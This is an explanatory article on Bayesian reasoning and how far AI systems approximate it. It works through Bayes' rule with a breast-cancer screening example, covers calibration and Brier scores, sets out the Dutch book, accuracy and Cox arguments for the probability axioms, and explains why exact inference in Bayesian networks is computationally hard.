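# How closely AI systems can approximate Bayesian reasoning under uncertainty

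## What Bayesian reasoning asks of a reasoner

A Bayesian reasoner handles uncertainty by holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject appeared in the 1760s, after his death. Statisticians use it to analyse data, and many philosophers treat it as a theory of rational belief. Computer scientists base some systems on it and use it as a standard for judging others. People use the term "Bayesian reasoning" for quite different requirements, so how closely an AI system can approximate it depends on the requirements chosen as well as on the system.

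### Credences and the axioms

The basic quantity is the credence, a degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three axioms that credences should obey:

- Non-negativity: no statement has a credence below 0.
- Normalization: a statement that is true in every possibility under consideration has a credence of exactly 1.
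- Finite additivity: if two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

A set of credences is coherent if together they obey the probability axioms. Familiar rules follow from these axioms. For example, "rain" and "no rain" exclude each other and together cover every possibility, so their credences must sum to 1. This is the complement rule, P(not A) = 1 − P(A). If the credence in rain is 0.8, the credence in no rain must be 0.2. Why a reasoner should obey the axioms is a separate argument.

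The other rules need conditional credence, the credence in one statement on the supposition that another is true:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is not 0.

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the conjunction rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Suppose the person whose credence in rain is 0.8 also thinks the train has a 0.5 chance of running late if it rains. Their credence in "rain and a late train" must then be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Since P(B | A) cannot exceed 1, no conjunction can be more probable than either of its parts.

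The rule of total probability splits a statement's probability across cases: P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B). If a reasoner has a credence of 0.8 in rain, 0.5 in a late train given rain, and 0.1 in a late train given dry weather, their overall credence in a late train must be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The axioms restrict which credences can be held together but leave most single credences free, including the 0.8 for rain.

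### Bayes' rule and a medical test

Bayes' rule governs change. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) becomes the posterior, the credence after the evidence. Moving from prior to posterior in this way is called conditioning.

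Gigerenzer (2011) gives a medical example in *What are natural frequencies?* In a region that screens for breast cancer, 1% of women have the disease. The probability of a positive test is 90% for a woman with the disease (the test's sensitivity) and 9% for a woman without it (the false positive rate). If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Total probability gives the chance of a positive result: 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0981. Bayes' rule then gives 0.009 / 0.0981, or 9.2%. (Most of the 160 gynaecologists whom Gigerenzer asked put it at 80% to 90%.)

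The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. Once we learn that a woman tested positive, we can rule out everyone who tested negative, which leaves 98 women, 9 of whom have cancer. In general, conditioning only sets the probability of whatever the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor, which keeps their ratios the same.

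The rule can also be written in terms of odds, which is easier to use when evidence keeps arriving. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, here 1 to 99. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains that conditioning on evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a positive test, the ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, 0.90 / 0.09 = 10. The odds go from 1 : 99 to 10 : 99, which is again a probability of 9.2%.

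Now the woman takes a second test, which is also positive. The posterior from the first test becomes the prior for the second, and the odds go up tenfold again.

| Evidence so far | Odds, ill to healthy | Credence that she is ill | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 99 | 1.0% | −2.00 |
| One positive test | 10 : 99 | 9.2% | −1.00 |
| Two positive tests | 100 : 99 | 50.3% | 0.00 |
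| Three positive tests | 1,000 : 99 | 91.0% | 1.00 |

The last column shows the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each positive test adds exactly 1. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, recommends the scale mainly because it gives a better feel for the strength of evidence. In percentage points, the first positive test adds about 8 and the second about 41, so the first seems weaker, though both are equally strong evidence.

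Multiplying in this way assumes that the tests are independent given the woman's true condition, so that once we know whether she is ill, the first result doesn't help predict the second. This assumption can easily be wrong. If a harmless cyst caused the first false alarm, it may well cause another. In the extreme case where the second test always repeats the first result, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 9.2%. Much of the difficulty in real Bayesian reasoning is in judging things the formula can't determine, such as whether two tests are independent.

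A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.91, about 0.11, and would have lowered the woman's probability from 1% to 0.11%. Weighting the two possible posteriors by the chance of each result gives 0.0981 × 9.17% + 0.9019 × 0.11% = 1%, which is the prior. A Bayesian can expect to learn something from a test, but cannot expect it to raise or lower the probability on average.

The evidence itself can also be uncertain. If a smudged printout leaves the doctor only 80% sure that the result was positive, ordinary conditioning does not apply, because it requires E to be certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule instead averages the probabilities given a positive and a negative result, weighted by how likely each result is: 0.8 × 9.17% + 0.2 × 0.11% = 7.4%.

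Priors can differ. A doctor whose patients all come from a high-risk group might start at 10%, and the same positive test would then give odds of 10 : 9, or 53%. Both doctors agree on how strong the test's evidence is, and both follow the rule perfectly. Bayesians disagree about which priors are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also want priors to be free from bias, which they take to mean, roughly, spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to.

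### Coherence, updating, calibration and accuracy

A coherent reasoner can still update wrongly. Suppose a doctor gives the woman a 1% chance of cancer before the test and 85% after it. The doctor is coherent at both times, because the credences in "ill" and "healthy" sum to 1 before the test (0.01 and 0.99) and after it (0.85 and 0.15). But the update is wrong, because by the doctor's own figures for the test, the chance should have risen only to 9.2%.

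KL divergence measures how far the doctor's estimate is from the correct posterior. For an exact distribution p and a reasoner's distribution q, it is the sum over all possibilities of p × log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two match. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The doctor who says 85% is 1.43 nats from the correct posterior, while one who rounded to 10% would be about 0.0004 nats away. The order of p and q matters, since swapping them changes 1.43 to 1.62. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use the measure to grade language models in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, and they put the exact posterior first. That choice heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still plausible, which they consider the worse error in science.

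Using KL divergence this way requires a known right answer, which nobody has for most questions, so the only check is what happens. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Accuracy is how close forecasts are to the truth case by case. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the usual measure, which takes the squared difference between each stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), sums over the possible outcomes and averages over occasions. A forecast of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, followed by rain, scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Scores range from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Many people now count only the error on the event itself, as the University of Virginia Library's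 *A Brief on Brier Scores* does, which halves every score for yes-or-no questions.

Brier's example shows why calibration is not enough. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who always said 0.3 would have been coherent and perfectly calibrated, and would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, earned a better score of 0.19. A constant forecast of 0.3 doesn't help someone decide which days to take an umbrella.

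A forecaster can also meet one of these standards while failing another. One who said 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain on all ten occasions would have been fully coherent but badly calibrated and very inaccurate, with a score of 1.14. Someone who gives 0.95 to rain and 0.10 to no rain has broken an axiom, since the two sum to 1.05. Yet if it rains, their squared errors total 0.0125, far better than the 0.5 of a coherent person who said 50-50.

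The Weather Bureau's early forecasts were clearly miscalibrated. In a longer run of 85 forecasts, Brier found that it rained after only half of those that gave rain a probability of 80% or more. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, so the forecasters had some ability to predict it, but their probabilities needed adjusting.

Brier also wanted a score that forecasters could not game, and the squared error has this property. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.3 gets the best expected score only by reporting 0.3. Training a neural network with such a score likewise rewards it for outputting the probability that fits its information.

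### What it can mean for a machine to be Bayesian

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights, which training changes repeatedly to reduce error on examples. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, which may be a word or part of a word. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Chatbots produce answers by picking one token after another from these probabilities.

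The simplest way for a machine to be Bayesian is to calculate with Bayes' rule explicitly. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, use a program that does this in a task where an assistant recommends flights to a user with unknown tastes. The program keeps a probability for each combination of tastes on its list, such as a strong dislike of stops and indifference to price, and for nothing outside that list. After each of five rounds, it receives the user's choice among three flights and multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that choice given those tastes. Anyone can inspect the prior, the likelihood and the posterior in the program.

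A machine can also be Bayesian in its predictions, whatever goes on inside it. Its predictions are Bayesian if they match the posterior predictive, which is the probability of the next observation averaged over all hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability. In the screening example, a woman's first test has a 9.8% chance of being positive. If it is positive, the chance that her second test is too is 0.0917 × 0.90 + 0.9083 × 0.09, or 16.4%. A network trained on many women's test results, without being told who was ill or given Bayes' rule, would minimize its penalty by outputting these same probabilities. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) state the general result in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, which is that the predictor with the lowest possible average penalty is the posterior predictive. Their small networks came within about 0.0008 nats of it on one task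 and 0.0001 on another. They note that this describes the function from input to output, and that they claim no posterior over the network's weights.

So a network can match Bayes' rule without obviously containing it. *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that there is no conflict here because Bayesian models and neural networks describe a system at different levels. That seems right, but it leaves open how far a match on the tasks tested will carry over to others. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested a language model that Qiu and colleagues had trained to imitate the flight program. It chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Tsvilodub's team then tested whether the model represents the right beliefs internally, whether those beliefs cause its recommendations, and whether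 it turns them into recommendations as the program does. The model did less well as the requirements got stricter.

The predictive sense can be misleading when applied to general language models. Lecture slides from Princeton University equate training with learning a probability distribution and prompting with conditioning that distribution. This is nearly true by construction as a statement about text, since the model outputs a probability for the next word given the earlier ones, but it doesn't imply that the model weighs hypotheses about the world. The question of whether it does arises most clearly in in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines whether a predictor trained without an explicit hidden variable behaves as if it were inferring one.

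Finally, researchers can ask a language model for probabilities and check whether the answers follow the rules of probability. These elicited probabilities come either from the model's stated answer or from the probabilities it gives to its next words. A model that excels at predicting text might still give one team a 60% chance of winning a match and its opponent 50%, because people write such things. Filbry and colleagues test this kind of coherence separately from calibration, so that a failure shows a fault of logic rather than missing knowledge. They ask related questions about future events both within one chat and in separate chats. Separate chats are the harder test because the model has no access to its earlier answers and cannot adjust the later ones to fit.

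## The arguments that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms

Someone who gives a credence of 0.6 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation has broken the complement rule. Three well-known arguments are meant to show that this is a mistake in reasoning. They concern betting, accuracy, and the properties that any numerical scale of plausibility must have. Each depends on at least one premise that a critic can reasonably reject. They apply only to credences held at one time, so changes of belief need separate arguments.

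### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by a person's own credences, that together lose money whatever happens. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in a 1926 essay, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. They would then consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and for one that pays $1 if A is false. A bookie sells them both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so they get $1 back and lose $0.20. If their credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookie would have bought both tickets from them for a total of $0.80 and collected $1.

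The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* breaks the argument into steps, roughly as follows:

1. A person with credence q in a statement should be willing to buy or sell, for $q, a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true.
2. If those prices break the probability axioms, a bookie can choose bets at those prices that guarantee the person a loss.
3. It is irrational to have credences that leave one open to a sure loss.
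4. So credences should obey the axioms.

Step 2 is a theorem, and similar constructions cover each axiom. For additivity, suppose someone gives each of two horses a 0.3 chance of winning a race, but gives only a 0.5 chance that one of the two wins. A bookie sells them a ticket on each horse that pays $1 if that horse wins, for $0.60 in total, and buys from them, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if either horse wins. If either horse wins, the person collects $1 and owes $1, and otherwise no ticket pays, so they lose $0.10 in every case. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. The argument also needs this result, because without it obeying the axioms might offer no protection.

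Critics of step 1 ask why anyone should bet at their credences. People may refuse to gamble, or fear losing a large sum, or feel what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Credence and fair price can also come apart for someone who is happy to bet. A student who knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which, might sensibly be 50% confident in it. The student also knows that $0.50 cannot be the right price, because the axioms allow only 1 or 0 for such a formula. (The demand that a reasoner know all logical truths causes trouble well beyond betting.)

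The loss in step 3 is also only possible, not certain. An incoherent person can avoid bookies, and might even profit from a careless one. A bookie who bought the two 60-cent tickets instead of selling them would pay $1.20 and collect $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". It seems to cancel the original argument, since incoherence can lead to sure gains as well as sure losses. Hájek answers that sensible people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent person with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will buy both tickets at $0.40 each and make a certain $0.20. Everyone can therefore make sure gains, but only incoherent people are exposed to sure losses.

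Many defenders go further and use the bookie only to expose an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. Ramsey wrote that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The two tickets together guarantee exactly $1, but the person values them at $1.20 and a $1 banknote at $1. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (Christensen, 1996) compares this with a failure of ordinary logic. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" falls short of ideal rationality, and someone more confident of P than of "P or Q" seems to go wrong in much the same way.

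This version still assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. The usual reply is to have the bets pay in utility, a measure of how strongly the person prefers each outcome, so that every unit counts equally. Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value each dollar the same. But then the fault may lie in the combination of beliefs and preferences rather than in the beliefs alone.

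A person could also keep credences of 0.6 and 0.6, notice that the pair of tickets is worth exactly $1, and decline to pay $1.20 for it. Calling this inconsistent assumes that the values of separate bets add up, which is close to the additivity axiom that the argument was meant to support. The argument is stronger if it applies only to people who value each bet by its expected utility, weighting each payoff by their credence, and add up the results. Incoherent credences lead such people to judge a set of bets fair when it cannot be.

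### The accuracy argument

De Finetti also had an argument that doesn't depend on betting. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) recounts that his 1974 book distinguished two senses of coherence. The first requires that a person's prices not add up to a sure loss, and the second that no rival set of forecasts be certain to get a better Brier score. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce turned the second idea into an argument about belief. He argued that credences are meant to match the truth, so the ideal credence is 1 in whatever is true and 0 in whatever is false. It is therefore irrational to keep your credences if some other set is closer to that ideal in every possible case.

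The example of 0.6 and 0.6 fails this test. The Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors, comes out as follows:

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 improves the score whichever statement is true. In the usual term, 0.5 and 0.5 dominate 0.6 and 0.6.

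We can see why this always works by plotting the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other. The truth is at either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent credences are exactly the points on the straight line between them. The Brier score is the squared distance to the true point. The perpendicular from (0.6, 0.6) meets the line at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras, (0.5, 0.5) is closer than (0.6, 0.6) to every point on the line, including both possible truths. Moving there lowers the Brier score by the square of the perpendicular's length, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, whichever point is the truth. With more statements, the line becomes a many-sided solid whose corners are the possible truths, and the same reasoning applies. A point already on the line or in the solid cannot move closer to every corner at once, so no other credences dominate coherent ones.

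*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with two statements, one of which entails the other, as "heavy rain tomorrow" entails "rain tomorrow". Someone who gives 0.95 to heavy rain and 0.55 to rain is incoherent. The coherent credences 0.6 and 0.9 get lower, and so better, scores in every case: 0.17 against 0.205 if it rains heavily, 0.37 against 1.105 if it rains lightly, and 1.17 against 1.205 if it stays dry.

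The result depends on the choice of score. With absolute error instead of squared error, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would have a total error of 1.0 whether the proposition is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have the same error, so there would be no reason to move from the first pair to the second. Absolute error can even favor incoherent credences over coherent ones. Suppose exactly one of three horses must win. A coherent person who gives each a credence of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while someone who gives 0 to all three has an error of only 1, whichever horse wins, so the incoherent credences dominate the coherent ones.

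Defenders reply that absolute error is a bad measure because it is improper. A scoring rule is proper if, like Brier's, it gives a person the best expected score for reporting their own credence. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone whose credence is 0.6 expects an absolute error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6, but 0.47 from reporting 0.65. They would always want to report a more extreme credence than their evidence suggests. The logarithmic penalty used to train language models, by contrast, is proper. Predd and colleagues proved the dominance theorem for every continuous proper score that adds up penalties statement by statement, so the argument doesn't depend on choosing Brier's. Later work dropped the requirement that penalties be added up, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) investigates the weakest condition that could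 replace continuity.

This reply is good but not decisive. The definition of "proper" uses expected scores, and calculating an expected score for someone with credence p means giving weight p to one outcome and 1 − p to the other, which already assumes the complement rule. A critic who doubts the axioms can ask why a scoring rule should suit coherent people in particular.

Another worry is that the theorem can show that a person's credences are faulty without identifying the right correction. Suppose the person has excellent grounds for a credence of 0.6 in A, such as a long run of past cases. The obvious correction is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A. But the last row of the table shows that this is worse than 0.6 and 0.6 if A is false. The credences guaranteed to do better are near 0.5 and 0.5, which fit the evidence less well, so the right correction has to come from the evidence.

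### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox took a different approach in 1946 and expanded it in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). Cox used neither bets nor scores. As Van Horn (2003) describes it, Cox listed a few intuitive requirements for reasoning about plausibility and argued that only systems equivalent to probability theory meet them. The main ones are these:

- The plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a real number.
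- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.

Cox also required the functions in the second and third requirements to be smooth. He concluded that some change of scale turns the plausibilities into probabilities. For example, odds can be greater than 1, so they are not probabilities, but dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability. Someone who reasoned correctly in odds would therefore meet Cox's requirements, even though odds themselves don't obey the probability axioms.

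In the main step, a person can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by combining A and B first or by combining B and C first. Both routes should give the same answer, so the combining function F must satisfy F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). Cox showed that any smooth function with this property becomes multiplication once plausibilities are rescaled, and the product rule of probability follows.

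This step has a gap because the mathematics requires the two routes to agree for all numbers, but they only have to agree for numbers that actually occur together as someone's plausibilities. Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) uses this gap to construct a counterexample with 12 possibilities. In ordinary probability, 3/5 × 5/11 × 11/19 equals 3/19 however the factors are grouped. Halpern made the two groupings end in different parts of the example, then shifted a tiny amount of belief, δ, in only one part. Combining 3/11 with 11/19 still gives 3/19, but combining 3/5 with 5/19 now gives (3 − δ)/19. The combining function is smooth and increasing, and the plausibility of "not A" is 1 minus that of A, so the example meets Cox's listed requirements even though no change of scale turns its plausibilities into probabilities.

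In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern accepted a correction. Cox had in fact noticed the problem and had assumed in 1946 that the grouping rule holds for all numbers. Halpern thought that this made matters worse, since it is hard to see why a rule should govern plausibilities that nobody has. The known repairs make different assumptions:

- The mathematician Jeff Paris proved a correct version in 1994 by assuming that the plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. This requires infinitely many possibilities, so the theorem no longer covers a roll of two dice.
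- Halpern suggests enlarging a finite problem with irrelevant events, such as endless tosses of a fair coin, until Paris's assumption holds.
- Alternatively, one scale of plausibility could apply to every problem, so that 1/2 means the same strength of belief in all of them. Taken together, the problems can then supply the missing values even if each is finite.
- Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, assume that the rules must still work if the same events happen again independently. Their version covers both dice and infinite problems.

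The last two seem the most natural, because people expect to use one notion of plausibility everywhere and to reason about repeated events. Halpern did not think the counterexample gave any reason to abandon probability, and conjectured that every system meeting Cox's requirements is close to probability in some sense. None of the repairs changes the first requirement, that plausibility is a single number.

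### One number or a range

Halpern calls that requirement a strong assumption. If all beliefs are numbers on one scale, then for any two statements a person must be more confident of one or equally confident of both. But a person may be unable to rank the chance of rain in Lima next Tuesday against the chance that a little-known candidate wins an election. A single number also doesn't distinguish between knowing that the chances are even and having no information. A person may assign 0.5 to heads because they know the coin is fair, and 0.5 to a win by one of two unfamiliar teams only because they know nothing about either.

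Imprecise probabilities are meant to capture this. They represent a state of belief by a set of coherent probability functions, so that the credence in one statement can be a range such as 0.3 to 0.7. The Dutch book argument excludes such ranges only by assuming that a person has one price for both buying and selling. Hájek begins with this assumption and later relaxes it, and de Finetti built it into the set-up, in which one person names a price and the opponent decides who buys. Without it, a person whose range for both A and not-A is 0.3 to 0.7 can buy a ticket on either for $0.30 or less, sell one for $0.70 or more, and otherwise decline to bet. No bookie can guarantee them a loss, because buying both tickets costs at most $0.60 for a certain $1, and selling both brings in at least $1.40 against a payout of $1.

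But people whose credences are ranges may turn down a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga made this objection in 2010 with a pair of bets. The first loses $10 if A is true and wins $15 if A is false, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both makes $5 for certain. With a sharp credence of p in A, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and the second 25p − 10. At least one of these is always positive, so a person with sharp credences would never refuse both bets. For the range 0.3 to 0.7, each bet is worth between −$2.50 and $7.50, so a cautious person may refuse each one when it is offered.

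Supporters of ranges can reply that someone who knows both bets are coming should judge them together and take both. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 gave the same reply to the Dutch book argument, so neither side can easily accept it in one argument and reject it in the other. The accuracy argument doesn't settle this, because the Brier score is defined only for single numbers. The case for sharp credences is therefore weaker than the case against credences of 0.6 and 0.6.

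### Changing one's mind

The axioms constrain credences held at the same time. They define today's conditional credence P(A | E), but do not require anyone who learns E tomorrow to adopt it as their new credence in A. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed this out in 1967 and called the missing step the dynamic assumption of Bayesian theory. The doctor who moved from 1% to 85% after a positive test had coherent credences both before and after, so the arguments so far give no grounds for calling the change a mistake.

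David Lewis devised a Dutch book over time to fill the gap, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The person in the earlier example has a credence of 0.8 in rain and a credence of 0.5 in a late train, given rain. Suppose they plan to lower their credence in a late train to 0.25 if they see rain. A bookie who knows the plan sells them three bets today and, if it rains, buys a fourth from them tomorrow.

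| Bet | Price today | Return if dry | Return if rain and late train | Return if rain and train on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 if it rains and the train is late | $0.40 | $0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Pays $0.50 if it is dry | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Pays $0.25 if it rains | $0.20 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| After rain, the person sells for $0.25 a bet that pays $1 if the train is late | none | $0 | −$0.75 | $0.25 |
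| Total | $0.70 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Every bet is fair by the person's credences when they make it, yet they lose 20 cents whatever happens. In effect, they buy a bet on the train at 50 cents and sell it back at 25, and the side bets spread the loss so that they also lose on dry days. If they planned to raise their credence instead, the bookie would reverse every bet. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that this strategy can't guarantee a loss for someone who plans to condition.

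The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookie has to know the plan in advance. A person who has no plan, and just happens to have a credence of 0.25 when it rains, offers nothing to exploit. The argument therefore counts only against planning to break Bayes' rule. It is also unclear how much a loss spread over time can prove. A similar strategy works against anyone who violates the principle of Reflection, which requires a person's credence in A to be r on the supposition that they will have credence r in A in the future. William Talbott's counterexample is a person who ate spaghetti last night and eats it about one night in ten. In a year they will have forgotten the meal and will give it a credence of about 0.1, but they would be foolish to doubt it now. If a sure loss over time doesn't show that this person is irrational, it can't by itself show that breaking Bayes' rule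 is irrational.

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument from accuracy for conditioning. Before the evidence arrives, a person compares plans for which credences to adopt after each thing they might learn. Greaves and Wallace proved that, under a proper score, the plan to condition has the best expected accuracy. In the train example, the person's present credences in the rainy possibilities are split evenly between a late train and a punctual one, so a proper score makes 0.5 the best credence after rain. If the penalty is the squared error on "the train is late", the expected penalty after rain is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and 0.3125 for a credence of 0.25.

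This guarantee is weaker than dominance, because conditioning is best only in expectation, and that expectation is calculated from the person's own prior, which they must already trust. If it rains and the train is on time, the credence of 0.25 will have been more accurate. The proof also concerns only which plan to make. Someone who has already departed from the plan and adopted 0.25 will judge, by that new credence, that 0.25 is the most accurate choice. They need a further reason to return to the plan, such as that nothing they learned justified leaving it.

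Both arguments also make assumptions about what a person might learn. In the standard version, the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, as "rain" and "no rain" do. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, stresses that the betting theorems depend on such assumptions. Real evidence often doesn't meet them.

Jeffrey's rule deals with one kind of untidiness, where experience changes a credence without making anything certain, as when the smudged printout left the doctor 80% sure of a positive result. In symbols, the rule is:

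P_new(A) = P_old(A | E) × P_new(E) + P_old(A | not E) × P_new(not E)

Jeffrey's rule follows from the law of total probability if the conditional credences stay the same, meaning that the smudge changes the doctor's credence about what the result is but not about what each result would mean. In 1980, Brad Armendt constructed a betting strategy against anyone who plans to update by a conflicting rule, and it has the same limits as Lewis's. The conditional credences can change, however. If nurses handle the printouts of sick patients more often, a smudge is a sign of illness, and the doctor's credence in illness given a positive result should rise. For this sort of reason, Jeffrey did not treat the rule as a strict requirement. The rule also does not determine where the 80% comes from.

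### What a coherent person may still believe

Even if all of these arguments succeed, a person could still give a credence of 0.99 to the Moon being made of cheese and 0.01 to it being made of something else. These credences sum to 1, so no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. No other credences are certain to be more accurate, because any that are more accurate if the Moon is not made of cheese are less accurate if it is. The credences also meet Cox's requirements.

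Someone who is 99% confident that the Moon is made of cheese may stay that confident even after conditioning on all the evidence. If they are shown a piece of lunar rock, they may reply that a space agency would be just as likely to produce one if the Moon were cheese and the agency were hiding it. By their own credences the likelihood ratio is then 1, so they correctly stay at 0.99. The arguments do require their other beliefs to fit with this one. If they are certain that all cheese is edible, for example, they must be at least 99% confident that the Moon is edible. Any objection to the 0.99 itself has to come from the facts or from a view about which priors are reasonable.

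## Why exact Bayesian reasoning is out of reach for any computer

Coherence requires every credence to be consistent with every other, and the number of combinations to consider doubles with each added yes-or-no statement. Two statements, such as "it is raining" and "the train is late", give four combinations. With n statements there are 2^n combinations, and a complete set of credences needs a probability for each. For 30 statements, that is a table of 1,073,741,824 entries, which takes about 9 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. A hospital's list of diseases, symptoms and test results can easily run past 300 statements, and a table for 300 would have about 2 × 10^90 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

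### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network avoids most of this table by assuming that each statement depends directly on only a few others, called its parents. The network is a diagram with an arrow to each statement from each of its parents, and the arrows never form a loop. Each statement has a small table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the small tables gives the probability of a complete combination of values.

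In the screening example, a harmless cyst could cause repeated false alarms, and a network can take this into account. Suppose 10% of women have such a cyst, whether or not they have cancer:

| Statement | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| She has cancer | None | 1% |
| She has a cyst | None | 10% |
| First test is positive | Cancer, cyst | 90% with cancer, 72% with only a cyst, 2% with neither |
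| Second test is positive | Cancer, cyst | The same |

The false positive rate is still 9%, since 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.09, so one positive test still means a 9.2% chance of cancer. If the woman has cancer, the probability of two positive tests is 0.9² = 0.81. If she doesn't, we add up the cases with and without a cyst: 0.1 × 0.72² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0522. The odds of cancer are then 0.01 × 0.81 to 0.99 × 0.0522, a probability of 13.6%, compared with 50.3% when we treated the tests as independent.

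This network needs 10 numbers (one each for cancer and the cyst, and four for each test). The full table needs 15, because its 16 entries must sum to 1. With ten tests instead of two, the network needs 42 numbers and the full table needs 4,095. A network of 300 statements with at most three parents each needs no more than 2,400 numbers. These smaller counts are enough only if the network's assumptions about which statements depend on which are correct. If a careless technician can spoil both tests, for example, the network needs another statement and more arrows.

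### The cost of exact answers

A network that takes little memory to store can still require a lot of computation. The calculation above added up two cases because the cyst was unobserved. With k unobserved statements there are 2^k cases, so the exponential growth returns. Good algorithms save work by reusing partial sums, but in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that probably no algorithm can save enough work to be fast on every network.

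A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One NP-hard problem is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can each be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one for every formula that has one.

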